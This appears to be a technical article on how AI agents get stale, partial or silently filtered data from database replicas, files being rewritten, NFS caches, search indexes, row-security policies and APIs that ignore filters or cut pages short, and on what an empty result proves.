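Half a second after the refund, the replica shows the order as it was 1.5 seconds before the refund. The agent needed to wait at least another 1.5 seconds before looking. A second check can make things worse. If the agent checks again at 3 seconds, it finds exactly one refund of £40 and can tell the customer that everything is in order, although the shop has paid £80.

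If the model had taken 3 seconds to request the lookup, the replica would already have had the refund, and the agent might not have issued a second one. A company that switches to a faster model could therefore start issuing double refunds without changing anything else. An idempotency key, a label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request, would have prevented the second payment.

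The formula for outdated web pages would badly underestimate this risk because it assumes that the agent reads at a time unrelated to the change. Here the agent reads because it has just changed the order, so the replica is certain to be out of date for the first 2 seconds. For an order that changes once a month on average, the formula would put the chance that a 2-second-old copy is outdated at less than one in a million.

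### The four session guarantees

Terry, Demers and colleagues (1994), in *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data*, proposed a remedy that doesn't require every copy to be current. They were designing a storage system for mobile computers that often lost their connection, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. A session, in their sense, is the series of reads and writes that an application makes while it runs. They defined four guarantees for it:

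| Guarantee | What it promises | What can happen at the shop without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read Your Writes | Reads reflect all earlier writes in the session | The agent issues a refund and can't find it |
| Monotonic Reads | Later reads include every change that earlier reads reflected | The agent finds a refund, looks again and finds none |
| Writes Follow Reads | Every copy applies a write after the changes that the session had read before making it | A colleague finds the agent's reply to a complaint but not the complaint |
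| Monotonic Writes | Every copy applies the session's writes in their original order | A customer's old address overwrites the new one |

The double refund is a failure of Read Your Writes. Monotonic Reads held throughout, because the replica never went back to an earlier state.

To provide Read Your Writes, Terry and colleagues gave every write an identifier and added a session manager that lists the session's writes. Before each read, the session manager checks that the chosen copy of the database contains all of them. If not, it tries other copies, and if none is up to date, it reports that it can't meet the guarantee. An agent's harness could do the same, so that the agent would see an error instead of an outdated order that doesn't show the refund.

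The guarantee covers only the session's own writes. The agent could still read a stock level that predates another customer's purchase, and it might not read back the value it wrote, because somebody else may have changed it since.

The length of a session also matters. On Grapevine, an early replicated system, people who had just changed their password sometimes got an "invalid password" message because the login program had contacted a server that didn't have the new password yet. Terry and colleagues proposed giving each user a session that lasted as long as the account, through logouts and restarts. Agents need something similar when they hand over work. If one agent issues a refund and another takes over the conversation, the second agent's reads are safe only if the harness passes on the first agent's list of writes.

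PostgreSQL is adding support for this in version 19 (PostgreSQL, 2026). PostgreSQL's *WAIT FOR* explains that every change has a position in the primary's log. After a write, the application saves this position, tells a replica to wait until it has applied the log up to that point, and then reads from the replica. If the replica takes longer than a chosen time limit, the command returns an error by default. The application or the software that manages its connections has to store the position, so the harness should handle this without involving the model.

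The command doesn't work inside a Repeatable Read transaction. Even if it did, a snapshot taken before the refund wouldn't include the refund, however long the replica waited.

*Reading your own writes with WAIT FOR LSN in Postgres 19* describes the usual workarounds for replica lag in earlier versions. Developers send a user's reads to the primary for a few seconds after each write, or query the replica repeatedly until the change appears. Sending reads to the primary for 5 seconds would have prevented the double refund, but later reads could still return the old value if the replica lagged by more than 5 seconds.

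No design can provide Read Your Writes and also answer every request during a network failure. *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* explains that a failure may cut a program off from the server that accepted its write, and that the servers it can still reach may never have received that write. Those servers must then either answer without the write or not answer at all. If the write was a refund, no answer is better, provided the agent doesn't take it to mean that the refund failed.

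### How often reads are stale

*Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2012) calculates how soon a completed write shows up in later reads. It covers databases modelled on Amazon's Dynamo, such as Cassandra (but not DynamoDB, which has a different design). These databases store each item on N machines. A write counts as complete once W machines have confirmed it, and a read returns the newest value among the first R replies.

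If R + W is greater than N, the two groups must overlap, so a read includes at least one machine with the latest completed write. Operators often choose smaller values of R and W because waiting for fewer machines is faster. Cassandra's defaults at the time were N = 3 and R = W = 1. If a write reached only one of the three machines, a read from a random machine would miss it two times out of three. But the database sends the write to all three, and the other two usually receive it moments later, so the risk drops quickly.

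How soon reads return a newly written value depends on the delays between machines, which Bailis and colleagues simulated. They tested their predictions on a real Cassandra cluster and found a typical error of 0.28%. In the simulations, when writes took an average of 0.25 milliseconds to reach a machine, a read immediately after a completed write was current 94% of the time, rising to 99.9% after 1 millisecond. When writes took an average of 10 milliseconds, an immediate read was current only 41% of the time, and reaching 99.9% required a 65-millisecond wait.

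They also used delay measurements from two large internet companies. In one system, reads had a 99.9% chance of returning the latest value 1.85 milliseconds after a write with solid-state drives, and 45.5 milliseconds after a write with spinning disks. The other system took 202 milliseconds to reach the same level, but its weaker consistency setting had cut the slowest combined read and write times from 230 milliseconds to about 43. Operators accept some stale reads to get this kind of speedup.

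These results suggest that a check half a second after a refund would nearly always succeed in a healthy system of this kind. The 2-second lag in the refund example is much longer. Even if each check had a 99.9% chance of finding the refund, a shop that checked 5,000 refunds a day would miss about five of them.

An agent can't tell from a reply whether the value is stale. Bailis and colleagues point out that the database would need strong consistency to detect this at the moment of reading, and it could then return the current value instead. The database can detect a stale value slightly later, when the remaining machines reply, and warn the application, but an agent needs that warning before it acts.

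In *Existential Consistency*, Lu, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2015) measured stale reads among Facebook's real users. Over 12 days in August 2015, they recorded every request for one in a million items in Facebook's database, more than 2.7 billion requests in total. They then looked for reads that returned a value older than the latest completed write.

Lu and colleagues found 3,399 stale reads among 937 million reads of items such as users and posts, or about one in 276,000. For connections between items, such as friendships and likes, the rate was about one in 185,000. They counted only cases that differences between the machines' clocks could not explain, so the true rates were probably somewhat higher. Counting the excluded cases would have almost doubled the rate for items.

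The low rates depended heavily on how people use Facebook. Only one in 450 operations on items such as posts was a write, and about three-quarters of these items had no writes at all, so reads of those couldn't be stale. Facebook also usually sends all of a user's requests to the same group of caches, which is designed to show any change made through it immediately. Only about one request in 1.8 million failed to show such a change.

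An agent's reads may be quite different, because an agent that checks its work reads the same record right after changing it, and its tools for writing and reading may connect to different copies. The average rate over all reads is a poor guide to how often such an agent gets a stale value. Suppose one read in 100,000 comes immediately after a write, and 59% of those reads are stale, as in the simulation with 10-millisecond writes. The overall rate is then 0.00059%, close to the rates at Facebook, but an agent that always checks immediately would get a stale value more than half the time.

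Average rates also hide periods when something breaks and a system performs much worse. Lu and colleagues describe an incident in which Facebook was slow to clear old entries from its caches. The effect on photo comments levelled off at about 10% of requests, which could return different answers depending on which cache handled them. This figure measures disagreement between caches, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates of stale reads. A person who can't find their own comment may refresh the page or post it again, and an agent that can't find a refund it has issued may issue it again.

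Facebook kept passwords in a system that always returns the latest value, rather than relying on the low average for everything. *Consistency across Read-Optimized Online Stores at Facebook*, by Shi, Pruett and colleagues, describes a later system, FlightTracker, which gives users Read Your Writes consistency (they see their own updates) even though the underlying storage is only eventually consistent.

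### Several agents and the same data

Researchers have recently begun to apply these ideas to agents that share data. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a test in which two agents worked on the same live system. One was correcting the software versions of several services, and the other read the version of one service before the repair was finished. Both agents did what they had been told, but their combined actions left the system in the wrong state.

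Some developers try to prevent such conflicts by giving each agent its own set of files to change. *CoAgent* argues that this doesn't help here, because the agents still read each other's data. Running one agent at a time helps, especially if the next agent either inherits the full, updated context or starts with an empty one and rereads everything. However, this is slower than running the agents in parallel.

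Database isolation alone may not stop one agent from reading another's half-finished repair. A repair can take several minutes and many separate transactions, and the database makes each step visible as soon as it commits, even if it never allows dirty reads. A single transaction around the whole repair would hide the intermediate steps, but it would have to stay open while the model runs.

Another option is to give each agent a snapshot that lasts until the model has finished writing. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) considers this feasible but resource-intensive, because models take so long to respond. Separate copies keep agents from interfering with each other while they work, but *CoAgent* notes that nobody can simply make a private copy of a live production database. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes isolating the agents' contexts and workspaces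 as well as their data, and checking for conflicts after the agents finish.

Such a check needs to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't, as the title of *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) suggests. An agent that read a stock of 50 kettles can still sell one if there are now 49, but not if it read a stock of 1 and there are now none.

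## Files read while they are being written

A program that opens a file halfway through a rewrite gets a partial read, because ordinary files have nothing like a database transaction, which hides changes until it commits. Agents constantly read files, including source code, logs, exported tables and the output of commands they have just run. The text usually doesn't show whether the write had finished.

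### How a file becomes empty, short or mixed

Suppose a nightly job at the shop rewrites `stock.csv`, a table with one row for each of 1,000 products. The simplest method is to open the file, write the new rows and close it. Programs that do this usually truncate the file when they open it, which cuts it to length 0 (Linux manual page *open(2)*). Yesterday's rows therefore disappear before the job writes any of today's.

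The new rows also arrive in batches. As the Linux manual page *setbuf(3)* explains, programs normally save up their output for a file in a buffer, an area of memory, and write it as a block. Let the 1,000 rows take up 39,800 bytes and each block hold 4,096. The job has to look up every product, so it produces only 10 rows a second:

| Seconds | What the job does | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|
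| 0 | Opens and truncates the file | Nothing |
| 10.3 | Writes the first block | 102 rows and part of another |
| 61.7 | Writes the sixth block | 617 rows and part of another |
| 72.0 | Writes the seventh block | 720 rows and part of another |
| 100 | Writes the remaining rows and closes the file | All 1,000 rows |

Even a single block can be only partly written. The Linux manual page *write(2)* states that a write can succeed after transferring only some of the data, for instance because the disk is nearly full. The program then has to write the rest itself, and if it doesn't check, the file stays incomplete.

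Buffering also affects logs. A program normally sends each line to a terminal as soon as the line is complete, but when its output goes to a file, it waits until it has a full block to write. Suppose an agent starts a server in the background, sends its output to a log file, and checks the log for the word "ready". The server may have been running for a minute with that word still in its buffer. The agent may see an empty log, conclude that the server failed to start, and launch a second one.

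When a program overwrites a file without truncating it first, the file has new rows at the top and old ones further down until the program finishes, and a single read can return both. Czerner (2011), who proposed a change to the widely used Linux file system ext4, explained that its reads and writes were atomic, or all-or-nothing, only for individual pages of data, which are usually 4,096 bytes each. One read could therefore combine the results of several writes.

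Linux developers disagree about whether this is a fault. Hellwig (2025) argues that POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, has required atomic reads and writes since it began to cover threads, and that most Linux file systems ignored the requirement. Torvalds, the creator of Linux, calls the idea that reads are atomic with respect to writes "a feel-good bedtime story". Chinner says that XFS is the only Linux file system that complies. XFS makes readers wait for a write in progress to finish. Chi (2024) proposed removing this wait because it can be long when many processes use the same file. Even XFS protects only one write at a time, so a process can still read the file between any two of the nightly job's ten writes.

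An agent can also create a mixture by reading slowly. File tools often return a long file in sections, and the agent may think for a while between requests. If someone inserts ten lines at the top after the agent has read lines 1 to 500, the request for lines 501 to 1,000 starts by repeating the last ten lines of the first section. If someone deletes ten lines there instead, the agent misses the original lines 501 to 510, even though they were in the file the whole time.

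### Replacing the file in one step

The usual remedy is to write the new version to a temporary file and then rename it to `stock.csv`. The Linux manual page *rename(2)* states that the new file replaces the old one atomically, so no program ever finds the name missing. A program that opened the old version before the rename can keep reading it to the end. A read 65 seconds into the job now returns all 1,000 of yesterday's rows instead of 617 of today's, so the result is stale but complete.

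Writing to a temporary file and then renaming it over the old one protects a reader only if the reader opens the file once. A tool that reopens the file for each section can return the first half of yesterday's file and the second half of today's. Renaming also replaces only one file at a time, so if a shop keeps its prices in a separate file, `prices.csv`, an agent can read today's stock beside yesterday's prices. The temporary file and the final name must be on the same file system, because moving a file to a different one requires copying it, and a reader can read the copy before it is complete.

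The rename makes the temporary file's contents visible whether or not the file is complete. If the job fails after 617 rows and a script renames the file anyway, every reader gets only those 617 rows. An agent that searches the folder for the newest stock file may also open the temporary file by mistake. On some Linux file systems, a program creating a new file can prevent this mistake by leaving the file unnamed until it is complete.

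A crash can undo the protection because the operating system keeps recent writes in memory and saves them to disk later, sometimes in a different order. If it saves the rename before the data and the machine then loses power, `stock.csv` may be empty or incomplete after the restart, with the old version gone. The job can prevent this by calling `fsync`, which forces the data onto the disk, before it renames the file.

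For *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (2014), Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues recorded the disk writes of six Linux file systems in 16 configurations, then reordered them and left some out to construct possible states after a crash. The results varied widely, even between configurations of the same file system. In one common mode, when a program added data to one file and then renamed another, ext3 saved the data before the rename. Its successor, ext4, did so in that mode only if the user turned on a special option.

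Many file systems now recognise when a program writes a file and then renames it, and they save the data promptly. According to slides from a 2014 talk at the CMU SDI Seminar, this came about after a change in file-system behaviour caused widespread data loss. File-system and application developers blamed each other, and the file-system developers eventually restored the old behaviour for certain cases.

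Pillai and colleagues also examined 11 established programs, including Git, SQLite and PostgreSQL. They found 60 places where crash recovery relied on behaviour that a file system might not provide. Twelve could lose data and five could cause silent errors, while most of the others stopped a program from opening its data or made it report a failure. The count of 60 assumes a file system with very few guarantees. For the real file systems they modelled, the count ranged from 10 to 31. Both the programs and the file systems have changed since 2014.

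Calling `fsync` on a file doesn't guarantee that its name in the folder is also saved to disk, although most file systems do save it. A program that replaces a file by renaming a new one over it should therefore also call `fsync` on the folder after the rename. Otherwise, a crash can bring back the complete old file. An agent that read the new version before the crash would then have newer text in its context than the file on disk contains.

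### Truncated JSON and truncated CSV

The format of a file affects whether anyone notices that part of it is missing. A document in JSON, a common format for structured data, usually opens with a bracket and ends with the matching one. If the end is missing, a standard parser (a program that turns the text into data) reports an error, so the agent can try again.

CSV, the format of `stock.csv`, is plain text with one row per line and commas between the values. It needs no closing mark, so the first 617 rows of a 1,000-row file make a perfectly valid file of 617 rows. Suppose the shop has 12,000 items in stock, an average of 12 per product. If the missing products are typical, a program that adds up the truncated file gets

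617 × 12 = 7,404

which is 38% too low. Nothing marks this number as wrong, and an agent might use it to order thousands of items that the shop already has. The average is still 12 per product, so comparing it with yesterday's average wouldn't reveal the gap. Comparing the number of rows would. If the agent looks up one of the 383 missing products, it finds no row and may tell a customer that the shop doesn't sell it.

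The incomplete 618th row might reveal the problem, because some CSV readers reject a row with missing values. Others fill the gaps with blanks. The cut may also fall inside the last value, so that a stock of 120 becomes 12 and the row still has the right number of columns. An empty file can also be misleading. A JSON parser rejects it, but a program that adds up the stock in a CSV file may report a total of zero, as if the shop had sold everything.

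Logs with one JSON document per line behave like CSV, because every complete line parses by itself. An ordinary JSON file is safer, but only if a program parses it. A tool that just copies the text into the context reports success, and the model has to detect the missing final bracket.

### Files on another machine

Many organisations keep shared files on a server and access them through NFS, which makes remote files look like local ones. Each machine that uses the server temporarily stores the files' attributes, such as size and modification time. According to the Linux manual page *nfs(5)*, a Linux machine keeps a file's attributes for 3 to 60 seconds by default and a folder's for 30 to 60 seconds. On AIX, IBM's version of Unix, the default minimum for a file is 30 seconds rather than 3, according to IBM's *NFS file-attribute cache tuning*.

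NFS guarantees that if one machine closes a file and another then opens it, the second gets the changes. The writing machine sends its changes to the server when the program closes the file, and the reading machine checks with the server each time it opens the file. Until the file is closed, the writing machine may delay sending new data to the server, so a log that is growing there can look unchanged from the agent's machine.

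The promise also doesn't cover a program that checks a file's attributes without opening it. A harness might compare the file's modification time with the one it recorded earlier and reread the file only if the two differ. On NFS, the harness may get the old time from the local cache and skip the reread, even though opening the file would have returned the new version.

NFS clients also cache failed file lookups. Suppose an agent looks for `report.csv` and gets "no such file", then a job on another machine creates the file five seconds later. If the agent looks again ten seconds after its first attempt, it may get the same error, because its machine can reuse the earlier result until the folder's cached attributes expire. An agent that takes the second error as confirmation that the file is missing might run the job again.

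Administrators can turn off the caching of attributes or folder entries, but this slows file access. Turning off attribute caching doesn't turn off data caching, and the Linux manual page for NFS recommends file locks for programs that must see exactly the same data. When several agents add lines to one shared log, simultaneous additions can corrupt it, because NFS has no operation for adding to the end of a file and a Linux machine has to imitate one.

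### Changes after the read

Even a complete read goes out of date if the file changes afterwards. Coding agents share their files with many other programs, some of which react to the agent's work. For example, a formatter, which tidies the layout of code, may run whenever someone saves a file. The agent's context still has the text it wrote, but the file now contains the formatter's version.

The harm depends on the editing tool. Some tools require the agent to quote the exact text it wants to replace. If the formatter has changed that text, the edit fails with an error and the agent can read the file again. A tool that edits by line number gives no such warning. If a colleague has added ten lines further up, the tool overwrites whatever is now on line 120.

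A build, which turns source code into a finished program, often generates files as well. If an agent corrects a mistake in a generated file, the next build may overwrite the correction. Switching to another branch in Git, which stores different versions of a project, can replace hundreds of files at once. If a colleague has unsaved changes open in an editor, the agent reads the last saved version, not the one on the colleague's screen. Another agent can also change files, and faster than a person can.

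A harness can refuse an edit if the file has changed since the agent read it, but first it needs a way to tell.

### Size, modification time and repeated reads

File size is quick to check, and a file that is still growing is clearly unfinished. But an edit can leave the size unchanged, as when a stock level changes from 3 to 5. The size can also be right before the contents are, because some download programs reserve the full length of a file at the start and fill it in as data arrives. Pillai and colleagues describe a similar effect after a crash, when a file can have its new length but contain garbage where the new data should be.

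The modification time catches many changes that the size misses. However, clocks have limited precision, so two changes in quick succession can get the same time. Version 4 of NFS avoids this with a separate change attribute that doesn't depend on the clock. Programs can also set the modification time themselves. For example, a program that restores a file from a backup may also restore its old time, so the file has just changed but looks older than before. A harness should therefore check whether the time is different, not whether it is later. A new time doesn't always mean new contents, because a program may have saved the same text again.

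Neither sign shows that a writer has finished. Between 61.7 and 72.0 seconds, the nightly job is still producing rows, but they all go into its buffer, so the size, modification time and contents of `stock.csv` don't change.

An agent that reads the file twice, one second apart, can therefore easily get the same text both times. The file changes about once every 10.3 seconds, so the chance that two such reads agree while the job is running is roughly

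1 − 1/10.3 ≈ 0.90

Waiting 11 seconds between reads would reveal that this job is still writing, but a job that waits a minute for a slow warehouse system would need a longer gap. If the job crashes after the sixth block, the file keeps its 617 rows until somebody runs the job again, and comparing reads before then won't reveal that the file is incomplete.

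## Results that are filtered or cut short before they arrive

Search services and APIs normally return a selection of what exists, so an agent can get an incomplete answer even when every file and database behind it is whole and up to date. Suppose a manager asks the shop's agent for all unpaid orders at the Leeds branch, of which there are 340. The list could be wrong for four reasons:

| Cause | What happens at the shop | What the agent gets |
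|---|---|---|
| Never indexed | The order search doesn't cover orders taken by phone | Too few orders |
| Withheld | The agent's account can't read orders from business customers | Too few orders |
| Filter ignored | The agent filters by "branch", but the API calls the field "site" and ignores the unfamiliar name | Unpaid orders from every branch |
| Cut at a limit | The API sends only the first 100 orders | Too few orders |

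An ignored filter returns too many orders, so checking for missing ones won't reveal it. If the API ignores the branch filter and also sends only the first 100 orders, the list includes orders from other branches and omits most of the Leeds ones.

### What a search index leaves out

A search tool can find only the pages in its index, and many websites restrict the crawlers that build that index, usually with `robots.txt`, a file that tells crawlers, by name, which pages they may fetch. According to OpenAI, a site that blocks its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, although ChatGPT may still show a link to it.

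*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 4.0% of the websites it examined blocked Google's search crawler and 6.0% blocked Perplexity's. A similar share blocked the crawlers that fetch a page when a ChatGPT or Claude user asks for it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) found a much wider gap, with nearly seven times as many sites blocking AI crawlers as traditional search crawlers. Its count appears to include crawlers that collect training data, which websites block more often. The blocks on search crawlers matter most for an agent's search tool.

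Website owners don't always make this choice themselves. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German parts of the web and looked for signals that opt out of AI training. Defaults set by website platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. Most of the Czech and Slovak signals cover only training, so they shouldn't remove a site from search, but in the other three countries many files also block AI search and assistant crawlers.

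The gaps in an index can also be related to the question. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, doesn't collect pages from sites that block its crawler. Lawenda compared the Slovak sites in Common Crawl with a random sample of 10,000 registered Slovak domains and found that the archive's list missed about a third of the sites that had opted out of crawling. An agent using such a list to count the sites that block crawlers would undercount them, because blocking keeps many of them off the list.

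*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), as cited by Lawenda, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a `robots.txt` file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A search tool that obeys these files may therefore find a false story more easily than its correction.

When a website blocks a crawler, an index may keep an old copy of a page that the crawler can no longer update. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) reports that many chatbots kept returning content after researchers took some of their own websites offline and blocked crawlers on others. The chatbots may have indexed the content earlier. Only Duck.ai stopped returning it in both cases.

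Some pages are missing for technical reasons. In its guide to offline search, OpenAI lists pages that require a login, depend heavily on scripts, are new or rarely visited, or are hard to reach from the rest of their site. Scripts can also cause a crawler to save only part of a page. If a shop's page loads its prices with a script after it opens, a crawler that doesn't run the script may save the product descriptions without the prices.

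Whether an agent learns that a page is missing depends on how it asks. When a user gives ChatGPT the address of a page that isn't in the offline index, ChatGPT may report that it can't open the page. An ordinary search simply returns other results without it. OpenAI lets developers see every address its live search tool retrieved, including those the answer doesn't cite, but this list can't include pages the search never found.

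Developers can narrow a search further with domain filters. OpenAI's tool accepts up to 100 permitted domains or up to 100 blocked ones. In an example from its documentation, a developer restricts a search about the drug semaglutide to five medical websites. If that search returns no report of a side effect, the result shows only that the tool found none on those five sites, but the agent could easily tell a user that no report exists.

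A website may also admit a crawler but show it different content from what a person would see. Cloudflare (2025), whose network handles traffic for many websites, says its customers use a score for each request to decide which bots to let in. A bot might get an error, a shortened page or a test to prove it is human. If the test arrives with status 200, a simple fetch tool may pass it to the agent as the page's content.

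*Is Misinformation More Open?* looked for this kind of active blocking by recording the status code and size of the replies from news homepages. Active blocking was less common than `robots.txt` rules, but misinformation sites seemed to rely on it relatively more. The paper also warns that it can have unintended effects, such as keeping out a company's search crawler along with its training crawler.

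### Rows withheld by permissions

Databases can hide individual records from a user without reporting an error. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes how an administrator can attach a condition to a table, such as "managers may see only their own accounts". The database then leaves out any row that fails the condition, even when it counts rows, so the shop's agent could ask for the number of unpaid orders and get 290 instead of 340.

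One example in the manual lets an administrator read a table of user accounts only from the machine that runs the database. Over a network, the same administrator gets an empty table with the note "(0 rows)", and a command to change every password returns "UPDATE 0", which means that no rows were changed. There is no mention of permission in either message. But a user who tries to read a column without the right to do so gets the error "permission denied". An agent can therefore get an error when a column is restricted but no error when rows are, even in the same table.

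A developer can easily miss this problem in testing. If someone turns on row security without writing a policy, PostgreSQL hides every row from ordinary users, but the table's owner and superusers normally still see everything. So a query that returns 340 orders from the developer's account may return none from the agent's.

Hidden rows can also cause confusing errors later. Suppose an agent searches for a customer by email address, finds nobody and tries to create a new record. PostgreSQL checks that email addresses are unique across all rows, including those the agent can't see, so it may reject the new record as a duplicate. This error seems to contradict the empty search result, and it is the better evidence of whether the customer exists. PostgreSQL's manual warns designers that such errors can leak information, which is also a reason not to mention hidden rows in ordinary results.

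PostgreSQL has a setting called `row_security` for work that needs the whole table, such as a backup. Turning it off makes the database return an error, without revealing the hidden rows, whenever a policy would have filtered the result. A tool that calculates the shop's total debts could turn the setting off to avoid reporting a partial sum. Doing so would be useless for a tool that should access only one customer's orders, because the policy is meant to hide the others.

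### A permission change that added rows

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused what Cloudflare called its worst outage since 2019. A similar failure could affect any tool that runs the same query for months, though Cloudflare's account doesn't involve an AI agent.

Cloudflare used a machine-learning model to judge whether requests came from bots. Every five minutes, a program produced a file listing the model's "features", the traits of each request that it uses to make this judgment. The program got the list by looking up the columns of a table by the table's name. The query didn't specify a database, but this made no difference at first because the account that ran it could see the columns in only one.

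At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving users explicit access to information about a second set of underlying tables, to improve security and reliability. The same query now also found columns in those tables and returned duplicates. The new rows accurately described real columns, but the program needed the list without them.

The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. Cloudflare wrote that the file doubled in size and contained more than 200 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, and its account doesn't explain the difference.

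The effects depended on which software read the bad file. Cloudflare's newer proxy, the program that handles traffic for its customers, crashed and returned errors to visitors. The older proxy failed silently. It kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many legitimate visitors.

Repeating the query didn't give a consistent answer either, because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually. A run could produce a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the cluster handled it. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led the team to suspect an attack. An agent that repeated the query on a part not yet updated would have got the old list and might have dismissed the first result as a glitch.

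### Filters that the server ignores

Cloudflare's query lacked a filter it turned out to need. An agent can get the same kind of result when the server discards a filter the agent supplied. In a survey of 15 public research APIs, Dip and colleagues tested how often this could happen.

For each API, Dip and colleagues made one request without a filter, one with the filter as documented, and two or three with a plausible but wrong name for the filter. For example, the gene database of NCBI, a US government service, restricts results to humans when the search text includes "human[orgn]". They sent `organism=human` as a separate field instead. If the server returned exactly the same count as it did without a filter, and no warning, they concluded that it had ignored the field.

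Ten of the 15 APIs did this for at least one wrong name. The other five rejected unfamiliar names with an error. The results for five of the ten show how much the size of the error varied:

| API | Correct count | Count with the filter ignored | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemical compounds) | 4,225 | 2,921,148 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 666 | 55,460 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 1,567 | 37,885 | 24 |
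| GitHub search (software) | 17,225 | 55,661 | 3.2 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife observations) | 11,212 | 18,185 | 1.6 |

The error is the total number of records divided by the number that match the filter, so narrower filters produce larger errors. Small errors may be harder to notice. An agent might doubt a count of 2.9 million compounds, but it has little reason to doubt a count of 18,185 wildlife observations.

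Dip and colleagues also tried correct filter names with mistyped values, such as a bad year or date, on the 14 APIs they could test. Six returned an error, and five used the value as given, which usually produced no results. The other three, Europe PMC, GitHub and iNaturalist, silently dropped the filter. In 15 further tests on these three, the counts were too large by a factor of 1.1 to 40.

The survey shows that these faults exist in well-known services, but it doesn't measure how often agents encounter them. It used hand-picked APIs and wrong names, and an agent with accurate documentation may never use those names. The research services in the survey may also differ from commercial ones.

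Li and colleagues tested services from 27 commercial vendors and looked for a way to predict silent failures. An API often comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts. All 111 requests that broke a rule in the schema, such as a list of permitted values, got an error. Of the 61 requests that broke a rule found only in the written description, 44 failed silently.

However, 110 of those 111 errors came from Monid, a service between the researchers and the vendors that rejected the bad requests before any vendor received them. The result therefore shows how well a program can enforce a rule it can read, rather than how careful the vendors are. The researchers disclose that they are employed by or otherwise affiliated with Monid. In a separate collection of 2,501 public API descriptions, they found that only 15.2% of the inputs had a rule that a program could check.

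Even a service like Monid may not reject a wrong filter name. Li and colleagues added an undeclared field to requests for five of the services behind it. One returned an error, and the other four ignored the field and sent normal results.

### Pages and token limits

Most APIs send a long list in pages, so that one request can't return millions of records. A program can often choose the page size, up to a maximum. Dip and colleagues requested pages larger than the documented maximum from 14 APIs. Six sent fewer records than requested, with status 200 and no error. Another six rejected the request, and two sent the larger page.

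ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical studies, shortened its pages this way but rejected wrong filter names and mistyped values. It and the ten APIs that ignored a wrong filter name make up the 11 with at least one silent fault.

A program can miss records if an API returns a shorter page than the program requested. Suppose the shop's agent writes a script to collect the 340 unpaid orders at Leeds. The script requests 500 at a time, but the API sends only 100. Many scripts stop when a page contains fewer records than they requested, because that normally means they have reached the end of the list. This script would stop after the first page and report 100 unpaid orders.

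A more cautious script might request another page to check that it has every order. If it asks for the orders from number 501 onwards, it gets an empty page, which seems to confirm that the list is complete. It should have continued from order 101, because it had received only 100 of the 500 records it requested.

The missing orders may also be the most important ones. If the API lists the newest orders first, the 240 missing orders are the oldest debts. An agent asked whether anybody has owed money for more than a year could search the 100 orders it received and wrongly answer no.

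Many APIs give the total number of matches with each page, so an agent could detect missing records by comparing that total with the number it received. But the harness may cut off the total. In their tests, Dip and colleagues showed the model only the first 1,500 characters of each reply. Zenodo, ChEMBL and DataCite put the total after the list of records, where it might have been cut off, so the researchers moved it to the front. An agent in ordinary use wouldn't have that help unless its developer had noticed the same problem.

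Search tools have similar limits, usually measured in tokens. OpenAI's search tool normally caps how much text it returns. Developers can remove this cap for some models when the work requires many pages, but searches then take longer and cost more. Even then, the search context is limited to 128,000 tokens, although the model itself may accept more. Another setting controls how much detail the model receives, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee a particular number of sources at any level.

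### What an empty result proves

Suppose a customer says they complained last month, but the agent searches the shop's records and finds nothing. The complaint may not exist, or the search may have missed it. The more likely the search was to miss an existing complaint, the less the empty result should change the agent's mind.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the record exists. Let c be the search's coverage, the probability that it would return the record if there were one. An empty result can occur because the record doesn't exist, with probability 1 − p, or because it exists and the search misses it, with probability p(1 − c). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the record exists after an empty result is

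p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If p is 0.5 and the search covers 70% of records, this is 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23. With 95% coverage, it falls to 0.025 / 0.525, or about 0.05. The starting probability also makes a large difference:

| Probability before the search | After an empty result, 70% coverage | After an empty result, 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
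| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

If a customer has a confirmation email, the agent might start with a probability of 0.9 that the complaint exists. If a search with 95% coverage then finds nothing, there is still a 31% chance that it exists, so the agent shouldn't tell the customer that they never complained.

How much an empty result lowers the probability that a record exists depends on the search's coverage of that kind of record. A search might include 95% of all complaints but only 20% of those made by phone. If the customer would have complained by phone, an empty result would lower the probability of a complaint only from 0.5 to 0.44. A restrictive database policy could hide all phone complaints, and then an empty result would leave the probability at 0.5.

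A search can also return nothing because the tool doesn't recognise the search term. One people-search service that Li and colleagues tested accepted "it" and "research" as department names but returned nothing for "engineering", with status 200. An empty result for that term is no evidence about whether there are any engineers. If there is a 20% chance that a tool won't recognise the agent's term, 95% coverage effectively falls to 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. The probability that a match exists despite an empty result is then 0.19 instead of 0.05.

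A second search helps only if it might find what the first one missed. If a record has a 0.5 probability of existing, an empty result from a search that covers 70% of records lowers that probability to about 0.23. Running the same search again on the same index leaves it at 0.23, because a record missing from the index the first time is still missing the second time. An empty result from a different search, with the same coverage but unrelated gaps, lowers it to about 0.08.

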